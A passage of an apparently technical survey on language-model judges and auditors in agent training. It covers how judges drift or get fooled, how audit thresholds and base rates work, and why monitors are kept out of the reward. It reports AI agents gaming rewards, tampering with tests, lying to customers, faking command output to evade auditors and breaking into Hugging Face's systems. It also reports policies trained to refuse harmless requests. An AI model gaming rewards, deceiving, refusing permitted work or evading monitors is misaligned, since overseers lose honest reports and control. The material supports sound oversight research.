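The gap may have stayed flat for a reason other than calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy with an ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. That judge was less well calibrated, with an average reward 9 to 13 points below the true accuracy, but its scores did not inflate either. Both judges were much larger than the policy, which may have made them hard to fool.

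The policy also got most problems right, which left limited room for a gap. A further experiment used only problems that the policy mostly failed, and about 17% of its answers in training were correct. The judge was now overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct. Even so, the share of wrong answers that it considered correct stayed at 9% to 10% for all 50 updates, so low accuracy evidently doesn't always lead to a large gap.

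The judge's false-positive rate at the start may matter more. Before training, about 51% of the policy's answers were wrong but accepted by Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge. For the judge on the hard problems, the figure was about 8%, so the policy had far fewer undeserved rewards to learn from. Consistent with this, a Llama model that judged its own answers in Zhou's tests accepted only 13% of its wrong answers at the start, and its scores inflated less. But the experiments also differ in training method, judge size and other respects, so the cause is uncertain.

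The calibrated judge's results come from one training run per reward, and Agnihotri and Kapoor were testing their own company's model. The training also lasted only 100 updates. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the ratings of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster, probably because the policies had found their trick by then. The flat gap over 100 updates therefore doesn't rule out that a policy would find a similar trick with more training.

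### From single answers to agents

Zhou, Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Agnihotri and Kapoor all trained models that give single answers. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* predicts what agents see, but isn't the agent in that experiment. The auditor of the flight-booking agent from the previous section is a closer example of an agent, since it held whole conversations.

The formula for the gap applies to agents too, because it needs only pass-or-fail verdicts and reference labels. The phone agent trained with the Qwen judge succeeded in about 26% of its tasks. On a labelled set of runs by other agents, that judge had accepted about 14% of failed runs. At this rate, false passes would add about 10 percentage points to the phone agent's reported success rate. If training raised the judge's false-positive rate to 90%, as it did on GSM8K, they would add 67 points. Failed runs that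 the judge accepts may be harder to produce than a wrong number with tidy arithmetic, because the judge can also see screenshots and tool results. But a long run gives the agent more places to make a false claim.

Making the judge answer first is harder with agents. In the parking task, the judge would have to find the nearest lot itself before looking at the one the agent opened, so it would need the same information as a checking program. Many tasks also have more than one acceptable result. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or an executable test, but leaves this to future work. In the case of the note that the agent never saved, the judge could write down before reading the run that a file with the given name and text must exist, but it would still need a way to look for the file.

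## When the judge itself changes during training

If an agent learns to exploit its judge, the developer can change the judge. Judges also change unintentionally, for example when they share weights with the agent.

### Four ways a judge can change

Some judges share weights with the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, for example, describes a model that gives feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions by voting over several verdicts. If the judge is always the latest version of the policy, every training update also changes the judge, in a direction nobody chose.

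A judge with its own weights changes if the developer retrains it alongside the policy. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a method that alternates between training a policy and training a critic, a model that writes feedback on the policy's work. The critic trains with GRPO while the policy stays fixed. The updated critic then guides revisions of the policy's outputs, and the policy trains with DPO on pairs built from these revisions.

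The developer can also revise the judge's prompt or rubric without changing its weights. The model's provider may replace it, so a developer who requests a commercial model by a general name, without a version date, may get a different model from one week to the next.

### What a change does to training

In the invented parking example from the first section, a judge that checks every condition in the task fails the two attempts that open the wrong lot, and each gets an advantage of −0.38. Suppose the developer then decides that the judge rejects too many good runs and tells it to be more lenient. If the judge then passes any attempt that opens a parking lot, the same two attempts would each get +1.29, and training would encourage the behaviour it previously discouraged.

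The next table continues the example with 100 runs from a checkpoint (a saved version of the agent) made before the change and 100 from one made after it.

| | Checkpoint before the change | Checkpoint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that open the nearest lot | 60 | 55 |
| Runs that open another lot | 15 | 30 |
| Runs that reach no lot | 25 | 15 |
| Strict judge passes | 60 | 55 |
| Lenient judge passes | 75 | 85 |

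The reward curve rises from 60% to 85%, although the agent now succeeds less often. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward would keep the worse agent. Regrading both checkpoints with one judge makes the scores comparable, but the lenient judge would still score the later checkpoint higher. The developer needs reference labels for both to learn which agent is better.

Stored verdicts also go out of date. Suppose the developer has saved preference pairs in which the strict judge preferred the nearest lot to another one. The lenient judge would call these pairs ties, so a DPO dataset that mixes old and new verdicts applies two standards. The old verdicts are correct in this example, but if the change had fixed a mistake in the judge, they would carry that mistake into later training.

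The reward curve doesn't reliably show whether a change in the judge affects what the agent learns. If a new judge adds one point to every score, GRPO subtracts the extra point along with the group's mean, so the curve jumps but the updates stay the same. If a new judge passes as many runs as the old one but chooses different runs, the curve stays level while the agent starts to learn something else.

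### One set of weights for writing and judging

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, studied a model that learns to write programs and judge them using the same weights. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 short Python problems. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that made up about 1% of the model.

In one run, the model trained only with GRPO. In the other, the same adapter also trained after each GRPO update to choose the better of two programs the model had written and to repair programs that had failed. This follows SPARK, which other researchers had developed for reasoning problems. Unit tests supplied the GRPO rewards in both runs, so the changing judge never affected them. The experiment therefore tests whether the extra tasks harm the model's programming, not what happens when an unstable judge gives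 the rewards.

The table compares the two runs after five rounds of training. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero if they are identical. HumanEval is a separate set of 164 programming problems.

| | Starting model | Tests only | Tests, judging and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
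| Average length of training answers, in tokens | – | about 180 | 95 |
| Training programs that passed | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| New problems solved, same source as training | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |

The KL divergence from the starting model was about 34 times larger with the extra tasks, even though that run had a stronger penalty for diverging. The ratio is so large partly because the other run barely moved. Answers shortened from 185 tokens in the first round to 86 in the sixth. Over the same period, the training pass rate rose from 59.3% to 69.6% while the HumanEval score fell from 79.9% to 77.4%, so someone watching only the training results would have thought the model was improving.

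After five rounds, the HumanEval scores differ by about four problems, and each run used one random seed, so Batjargal and Tomuro rely more on KL divergence and length. They think the extra tasks pulled the adapter towards their short answers, since a comparison takes only one token.

But learning to judge may have had little to do with the drift. Repair had twenty times the weight of comparison in training, and its targets were sometimes solutions supplied with the dataset instead of the model's own. The run with the extra tasks also took more update steps, and no control run took as many. Even repair didn't improve. The starting model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs, and the trained model fixed 3 of 36. Batjargal and Tomuro don't report how accurately the model compared programs, so it is unclear whether it became a better or worse judge. They suggest giving the judge its own adapter but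 had not tested this.

### A reward model that trains alongside the policy

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Cooper* that updating the reward model during training prevented a collapse. Their reward model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reads a mathematics problem, its correct answer and the policy's response, then gives a score between 0 and 1. They used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct twice, once keeping the reward model fixed and once updating it at every training step.

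With the fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test set fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the average training reward rose to nearly 1.0. Accuracy apparently kept falling, since it was 29.7% in the final results. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy's final accuracy was 58.1%.

The updates relied on a program called Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the correct one. Hong and colleagues tested it on labelled responses. Of the 360 it accepted, 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it recognised only 63% of the correct responses, because it often failed to read answers in an unusual format. They therefore used it mainly to find good examples. Each update worked as follows:

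1. The policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the reward model's scores train the policy.
2. The software picks one attempt that Math-Verify accepts.
3. A language model rewrites this attempt so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the result, the model tries again.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the altered copy, using the Bradley–Terry loss. If there is no valid pair, the software skips the problem.

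The reward model's own verdicts don't affect which pairs are chosen, so its mistakes can't become its training labels. However, the check on the altered copies is weaker than the check on the originals. In the test of Math-Verify, about 28% of the responses it rejected were correct. Still, few of the altered copies are likely to be correct, because the language model was told to make them wrong.

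It is less clear why the updates worked. They trained the reward model on altered copies of correct answers, not on the wrong answers the policy had used to fool the fixed version. Training on these copies may have made the reward model's scores depend more on the final answer, which would also defeat other tricks.

Updating the reward model worked much better than leaving it fixed, but only slightly better than using Math-Verify alone as the reward. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the policy scored 58.0% with the updated reward model and 57.5% with Math-Verify. With the fixed reward model, the five scores average 29.2%, although the paper gives the average as 38.9%. Experiments with Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern. The method also depends on a program that checks answers, which developers of agents often don't have.

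An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted the collapse. The fixed reward model judged 89.4% of a labelled set correctly, and the updated one stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. They differed in how they scored the outputs the policy had learned to write, and the labelled set contained no outputs of that kind.

The same thing happened in a newer experiment without a checking program. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising during training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

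To try to repair the reward model, they then collected replies with the habits it had wrongly encouraged, such as asking several questions at once, and paired each with a better reply to the same patient. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. After retraining, the reward model's accuracy on a test set rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained with it also improved at first and then got worse, mostly through different habits from before.

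These results suggest that repairing the reward model once may only replace one problem with another. But Hong and colleagues also had correct answers for their updates, which Baldo and colleagues lacked, so label quality as well as update frequency may explain the difference in outcome.

### Revising the criteria

Baldo and colleagues had more success when they left the reward model unchanged and added penalties during training. Every five updates, a language model reads 32 recent replies and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The software drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

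The counselling policy's final MindEval score was 3.80 with these changing penalties and 3.37 without them. In a similar experiment on creative writing, the final scores were 60.5 with the penalties and 54.8 without. In both experiments, the reward model gave the better policy a lower score, so choosing by that score would have picked the worse one. Baldo and colleagues treat the benchmarks as estimates of quality, and clinicians might rank the policies differently.

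Replies that began with "Okay" show how the reward for the same reply changed during training. Without penalties, their share grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it grew in the same way until the list included a penalty for this opening. After that, such a reply scored half a point lower than it would have a few updates earlier. The method can correct a habit only once it is visible in the replies. The penalties also prevented the decline when the policy gave up to four replies to a simulated patient.

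Laboratories also revise judges during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on MiniMax's reasoning model, describes language-model judges that favoured long answers. Testing the judges and trying to remove this bias beforehand often failed to keep it from affecting training. The team therefore monitors whether the policy writes longer answers without succeeding more often, and recalibrates the judge as soon as this happens.

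A policy can write and revise the criteria for its own rewards. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model rewarded only by rubrics it had proposed for its own reasoning became more accurate on reasoning tasks. With random rewards, it did not improve, and its performance dropped suddenly around step 200. Changing criteria can therefore still provide a useful reward, although random rewards are a weak baseline.

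A correction can also look successful while making the judge worse for training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a published method for removing a reward model's preference for long answers. Across answers to many different prompts, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, three of the four leading reward models now favoured short answers more strongly than they had favoured either short or long ones before. On mathematics problems, all four preferred long answers more strongly than before. The paper used the scores to select the best of several answers and did not train a policy on them. But GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, so it would be exposed to the same problem.

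### Rubric edits that pass the usual test

Before using a new rubric, a developer may check that the judge still agrees with human labels on a benchmark. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rubric can pass this check and still make the judge much worse on other data. The researchers tested Qwen3-14B as the judge on pairs of single answers that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. In the table, "harmful edits" are rubric changes that the researchers selected because they kept agreement on the benchmark but lowered it elsewhere. "Ordinary edits" were meant only to raise agreement on the benchmark.

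| Test | Benchmark, original → harmful edits | Other data, original → harmful edits | Other data, ordinary edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first test | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 60.4% |
| Helpfulness, second test | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Harmlessness, first test | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Harmlessness, second test | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 65.1% |

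The largest loss was 27.9 points, on a test where agreement with the benchmark had gone up. Ordinary edits had much smaller effects on other data, from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.4. A developer who revises a rubric in good faith should therefore expect a change closer to that smaller range, though even a loss of 4.7 points would go unnoticed on the benchmark.

Reading the rubric may not reveal the problem either, since people and language models tended to prefer the harmful rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. Changing the judge model didn't solve it. In the first harmlessness test, the same rubric lowered Gemma-3-27B's agreement from 82.2% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 73.1% to 54.3%. Requiring the rubric to keep its agreement on a second benchmark reduced the loss in the other three tests, but not the 27.9-point loss in this one.

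Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B policies on the judge's verdicts from either the original or the harmful rubrics. A third model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the resulting policies. When the training and test questions came from the other data, it preferred the harmful-rubric policy in only 40.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 41.7% of harmlessness comparisons. When both came from the benchmark, where the judge's agreement had held up, the figures were still only 43.1% and 33.7%.

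A change to the judge may not alter its agreement rate, because the judge can make the same number of errors on different pairs. In one case, the edited rubric gave more weight to brevity, and the trained policy gave one-word answers to questions that needed a short explanation. In another, the rubric treated refusal as the safest response, and the policy refused harmless requests. An agent trained on similar verdicts might learn to stop early or to report that a task is impossible, but these experiments did not include agents.

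### A new version from the provider

A provider's update can raise or lower a judge's score by a few points. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives results for three dated versions of GPT-4o on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average | Difficult chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 84.7 | 70.4 |
| August 2024 | 86.7 | 76.1 |
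| November 2024 | 84.6 | 71.3 |

A developer who moved to each new version would have gained two points on average and then lost them. On the difficult chat questions, the gain was 5.7 points and the loss 4.8. Differences this small may partly reflect chance, and the figures come from chat models that were two years old by 2026. Still, they show that a newer version is not always a better judge.

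The May and November versions have almost the same average, but each is wrong about roughly 15% of pairs. If these were different pairs, the two versions would disagree on about 30% of pairs. To find out whether a replacement matters, a developer would have to run both versions on the same trajectories and compare their judgments one by one, which is possible only while the old version is still available.

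### Keeping the judge fixed or updating it

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for keeping a judge fixed. If the reward for the same output keeps changing, it is harder to tell which actions deserve credit, and the policy may not converge. A fixed judge also makes an experiment easier to interpret, because the judge can't have caused a change in the scores.

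Researchers trained language models for chemistry on reversible tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction from its ingredients and the ingredients from the product. A frozen copy of the starting model receives the policy's output, and the reward is the probability this copy assigns to the original input. For example, if the policy names the right ingredients, the frozen copy should be able to predict the product from them.

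When the task was to find the ingredients, the policy could earn a high reward from this judge by repeating the product. Kong and colleagues closed this loophole with a program that checked the output's format. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 31.1% before training to 32.3% with the program, but fell to 15.7% without it. A developer can therefore sometimes fix a judge's known weakness by adding a separate check to the reward, without changing the judge.

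A fixed judge can also be good enough for a short training run. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes agents that propose ideas for improving machine-learning systems. During training, a frozen critic predicts whether each idea would improve the result, without anyone running the experiment. The policy gets +1 if "improve" wins a vote over several predictions and −1 otherwise. The policy still improved, most clearly on a graph-generation task. However, the tests of how many predictions to use lasted only 40 steps, while the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges took several hundred updates to find their most effective trick.

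The argument for updating the judge is that an agent's mistakes change as it learns. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) applies this to agents that revise their work after a critic diagnoses what went wrong. A critic that learned from an early agent's failures may give little useful feedback on a later agent's. The method therefore trains both models on the agent's current runs and rewards the critic for how much its feedback improves the agent's task performance.

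Whether an update helps depends largely on where its labels come from. Suppose a developer retrains the parking judge on recent runs, using the judge's own verdicts as labels. Many runs labelled as successes would end at the wrong lot, so retraining would strengthen the mistake the agent has learned to exploit. If people who check the map labelled the same runs, the judge would learn to reject those endings. The updates in *Cooper* resemble the second case, because Math-Verify selected the good examples independently of the reward model.

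A developer can also combine the two approaches by keeping the judge fixed during each round of training and updating it only between rounds. Scores within a round are then comparable, and old verdicts need regrading only when the judge is updated. Kong and colleagues tried a version of this over four rounds, and after each one a frozen copy of the improved model became the judge for the reverse task. Performance on the two reaction tasks kept improving in both directions, but less steadily when the model had to generate some of its own training data. They left a judge that changes within a round for future work.

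## Judges as auditors of agent behaviour

A judge that supplies rewards usually decides whether the agent did the task. A judge acting as an auditor looks for things the agent should not have done, such as lying to a customer, using a password nobody gave it, deleting files, or tampering with the tests that grade its work. Most runs contain no such behaviour, and there are usually too many runs for people to read, so the judge reads all of them and people read the ones it flags.

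### From a definition to a flag

An audit starts with a definition that separates the target behaviour from innocent behaviour that looks the same, such as a lie from a mistake. The preprint *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, which tests customer-service agents that have a business reason to refuse requests, such as avoiding a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. They look for lies only in conversations that follow a correct answer, which makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for a false refusal. A refusal is correct in 48 of the 112 cases, so a judge can't do well by flagging every refusal.

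The rubric turns the definition into questions the judge can answer from the transcript. In KnownLieBench, GPT-5.1 fills in twelve fields, including whether the agent made a false claim, the agent's exact words, and whether the customer noticed. A program then works out the label from these fields, recording a lie only if the quoted words appear in one of the agent's messages. This check rules out flags based on invented quotes, but the judge can still misread the agent's messages.

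Judges can score the many behaviours that are matters of degree. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, an auditor model puts the model under test into invented situations by playing the user and simulating the results of tool calls. A separate judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The judge collects quotations before writing its explanation because Anthropic found that judges invented fewer details this way, though it gives no figures.

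One dimension, "misaligned behavior", is a general category for anything concerning. Judges sometimes gave a transcript a high score on it, contrary to the rubric, apparently because the transcript contained something else worth reporting. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes helped, since judges could record the observation there.

The developer then sets the score at which a run is flagged. In an experiment on whether models report their organisation's wrongdoing to outsiders, Anthropic counted only scores of 9 and 10. Finally, a person reads the flagged runs and decides whether the behaviour is really there. Anthropic says the scores in Petri are mainly for picking out the most concerning transcripts for people to read.

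### Setting the threshold

The same score can mean different things from different judges. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had several judges rate Qwen3-4B's answers for reward hacking from 0 to 10. The model could cheat by replacing the function that tests its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or filling a biography with invented facts. The judges' prompt described reward hacking in general and how the answers were graded, but not the particular trick.

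Wong and colleagues used labelled answers to choose a separate threshold for each judge and task type, aiming to flag no more than 5% of honest answers.

| Task | Judge | Lowest score that counts as a flag | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| Coding | Qwen3-235B | 3 | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| Coding | GLM 5.1 | 4 | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Coding | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 84.2% | 11.1% |
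| Medical questions | Qwen3-235B | 7 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Biographies | Qwen3-235B | 10 | 29.4% | 25.4% |

Even a score of 1 from Kimi K2.5 was a useful warning. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the top score to 11.1% of honest programs, so no threshold could lower its false-flag rate to 5%. Qwen3-235B needed a different threshold for every task. On medical questions, its threshold kept false flags rare but missed about six hacks in seven, so an audit with few flags would be weak evidence that the model rarely hacks.

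Changing the threshold only trades missed hacks against false flags. It doesn't help when a judge can barely tell hacks from other answers, as with Qwen3-235B on biographies, although that result comes from only 93 answers. Wong and colleagues also calculated the rates on the same answers they used to choose the thresholds, so the rates may be worse on new answers. The study used single answers from a small model, so a developer who audits agent runs would need labelled runs to set new thresholds.

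### When bad runs are rare

In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 runs, of which 100 (1%) are bad. The auditor flags 90 of the bad runs (90%) and 495 of the 9,900 good ones (5%). It labels about 95% of runs correctly, but only about 15% of the runs it flags are bad, and its kappa is about 0.25. An auditor that never flagged anything would label 99% of runs correctly.

The next table shows how these figures change with the share of bad runs, while the auditor's error rates stay the same.

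| Bad runs | Agreement with the truth | Flags that are right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 15.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The auditor's discrimination is 85 points in every row. A developer who tests it on a set where half the runs are bad would see the results in the first row, but would get those in the third or fourth row in use. The third row is also realistic for a fairly good judge. With Kimi K2.5's error rates on coding, about 16% of flags would be right if 1% of answers were hacks.

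Whether it is enough for 15% of flags to be correct depends on how they are used. A person who reads all 585 flagged runs finds a bad one in every six or seven, compared with one in a hundred when reading at random. If software penalised the agent for every flag, more than five penalties in six would be undeserved. Reducing false flags would improve reliability more than catching more bad runs. Catching all 100 bad runs would raise the share of correct flags to only 17%, while flagging 1% of good runs instead of 5% would raise it to 48%.

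Reading the flagged runs doesn't show how many bad runs the auditor missed. In the example, the 10 missed runs are among 9,415 unflagged ones, and someone who read 500 of those at random would probably find one or none.

The auditor's flags are also a poor basis for estimating how common the behaviour is. The auditor flags 5.85% of all runs, and a developer who knows its exact error rates can calculate the true figure of 1%. But a developer who wrongly believes that it flags 4% of good runs would get an estimate of about 2%, and one who wrongly believes that it flags 6% would get a negative estimate.

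### An audit of 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol.

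The model searched the whole set twelve times, each time for a different behaviour. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one, and used a rubric to rate its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, searched the transcripts further, and wrote reports. People checked what they could, but the reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and METR says it had to rely substantially on the AI agents.

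One search for agents that had considered telling a human about the hacking returned ten hits, of which METR counts three to six as real. With so few hits, people could sort the real cases from the false ones, and false flags did little damage.

Missed cases were more serious. An early search for deception missed agents that had faked the output of their own commands in the transcripts. METR discovered some of these cases during later analysis and added a search for tampering, which found at least 96 successful cases. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the first search missed it. That search covered fewer transcripts, but its question about deception was probably also too general. Faked output is a problem for any auditor that reads transcripts, because it corrupts the evidence. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

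GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

### Testing an auditor before use

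KnownLieBench tested five candidate judges before choosing one. Two people labelled 60 conversations, in two sets of 30, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers used the first set while developing the judge's prompt, and the two people labelled the second only after the prompt was final. To qualify, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15% on both sets. The preprint defines the false-positive rate as the share of the judge's flags that people rejected, not the share of honest conversations that the judge flagged.

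Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified. The table's two columns of counts are calculated from the published figures, which imply that 42 of the 60 conversations contained a lie. The counts are averages over three gradings.

| Judge | Kappa, first set | Kappa, second set | Flags that people rejected | Lies missed, out of 42 | Honest conversations flagged, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
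| GPT-5.1 | 0.799 | 0.831 | 9.3% | 0 | 4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 | 0.923 | 2.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 | 1.000 | 2.6% | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0.601 | 0.974 | 0.0% | 6.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.581 | 0.858 | 11.0% | 1.7 | 5 |

GPT-5.1, which the researchers used for the benchmark, missed no lies but flagged about a quarter of the honest conversations. Because 70% of the conversations contained a lie, few of its flags were wrong. If only 10% had contained one, the same error rates would have made about two thirds of its flags wrong. DeepSeek failed the test because it missed lies, but it raised no false flags, so it could be the better auditor where lies are rare.

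Thirty conversations are enough to identify a judge that does little better than chance, but too few to rank judges that are all fairly good. A judge that agrees with people on 27 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash made five mistakes, all in the first set. If the mistakes had been distributed at random across both sets, all five would have been in the same set about 5% of the time. If Gemini had missed one fewer lie, it would have reached a kappa of 0.70 and qualified.

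The test is even less informative about false flags, because each set contained only nine honest conversations. DeepSeek raised no false flags in 18 honest conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. Ruling out a rate above 1% by the same method would require about 380 honest conversations with no false flags.

KnownLieBench also includes a check that needs no human labels. In a control condition, the agent has no business reason to refuse, so it should hardly ever lie. GPT-5.1 flagged about 0.7% of these conversations on average across 16 models, and at most 2.1% for any one model. Even if all these flags were wrong, the false-flag rate would be far below the quarter calculated from the human labels. The difference may be because the honest conversations in the labelled sets include justified refusals, which look more like lies. A developer therefore needs to measure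 false flags on the kinds of good run that the auditor will read.

Passing the test didn't guarantee similar results in use. The other four judges regraded stored conversations from three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had qualified, but the lie rates it reported differed from GPT-5.1's by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 3.4 to 6.4 points for the judges that had failed. Some of Haiku's replies were in a format the program couldn't read, and it counted those conversations as free of lies. Excluding those conversations, the difference was 5.4 points. An audit should send unreadable replies to a person instead of treating them as clean.

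The study's main comparisons still held under all five judges, including the finding that agents lie more often when told to than when they only have an incentive. This suggests that comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

To compare judges for Petri, Anthropic had five models score 555 transcripts from each of 14 models. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. o4-mini gave mostly 1s and 10s and underrated concerning transcripts. These comparisons do not show how often the judges' flags are right. Anthropic recommends that users test the judge on transcripts they have read themselves.

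Petri partly avoids the problem of rare events because its invented situations make bad behaviour more likely, so more of its flags should be right. But the scores can't show how often a model would behave badly in ordinary use, and Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic later reported that it had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

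### Keeping the auditor out of the reward

Subtracting reward whenever the auditor flags a run makes bad runs of the kind it recognises rarer, but doesn't penalise the kind it misses. In the example with 10,000 runs, the auditor catches 90 of the 100 bad ones. If the other 10 earn more reward than honest work, training makes runs like them more common. Suppose there are later 60 bad runs, all of the kind the auditor misses. Its true-positive rate has then fallen from 90% to zero, although the auditor hasn't changed.

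The audit would now raise only false flags, just as it would if the agent had stopped misbehaving. A clean audit would have been good evidence before the penalty that bad runs were rare, but it is much weaker evidence afterwards, because training has removed the signs of misbehaviour that this auditor can detect.

A second auditor can distinguish the two cases if its verdicts never affect the reward and it detects some of the runs that the first one misses. Another model that reads the same record may not be enough, since judges often share errors, so it helps if the second auditor has information that the reward judge lacks.

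A judge can audit an agent by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI monitors this reasoning in its internal coding agents and in training runs of its most advanced models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI warns that a model may learn to write misleading reasoning if the reward depends on the chain of thought, so it aims to keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

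This separation can fail by accident. During some of OpenAI's training, language models that helped set the reward had access to the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

One argument against keeping a detector out of training is that it then can't prevent cheating. If cheating earns reward, the agent keeps cheating while the auditor counts the cases. Training against a measure of bad behaviour can also work. KnownLieBench reports that training for honesty significantly reduced lying under a business incentive. But the same benchmark supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, so the result alone doesn't rule out that some lies became harder to detect.

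An auditor can influence training even when its verdicts are not part of the reward. When it finds cheating, the developer can correct the task, fix the reward or return to an earlier version of the agent. Repeating this until the auditor finds no more cheating also selects for agents whose cheating it misses, though much more weakly than training on its verdicts would.

The case for putting a detector in the reward is strongest when a program can check the behaviour, such as deleting a file, against a reliable record. For behaviour that only a judge can recognise, a developer who uses one detector in training needs to keep another out of training. Hiding the chain of thought from the reward judge may reduce its accuracy only slightly, since the agent's written reasoning helped the phone-agent judges little or not at all when they saw three screenshots.

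## How to detect and limit judge drift

A reward curve can rise because the agent has improved, because it has learned to exploit the judge, or because the judge has become more lenient. To tell these causes apart, a developer needs a record of which judge gave each verdict, a fixed set of labelled runs for testing the judge, and fresh labels for the agent's latest runs. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from chat answers, mathematics problems and deployed products, so it is uncertain how well the measures would work together on an agent in training.

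### Recording the judge

With every verdict, the developer should store the judge's model version, its full prompt and rubric, its sampling settings, and the version of the program that turns its reply into a label. Some providers make it difficult to record the exact model version. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, OpenAI offered dated model versions through its API but Anthropic and Google did not. The paper therefore treats its kappa values as valid only for the days of its model runs.

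Even a model version identified by its release date can behave differently over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a provider can serve the same version with a different system prompt, decoding setting or length limit. A developer can avoid most of these changes by running an open model on their own computers.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran two fixed versions of Claude Sonnet on the same items, and 5.2% of verdicts changed for one version and 14.7% for the other. A developer comparing an old judge with a new one therefore needs to know how much a single judge varies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 changed 27.3% of the items ranked in the top 30%, but running GPT-5.5 twice changed 18.2%, so only about nine points of the difference came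 from the new version.

Records help a developer restore an earlier judge, but they can't show whether a change made the verdicts better or worse. They also don't include changes the provider doesn't announce.

### Re-scoring an anchor set

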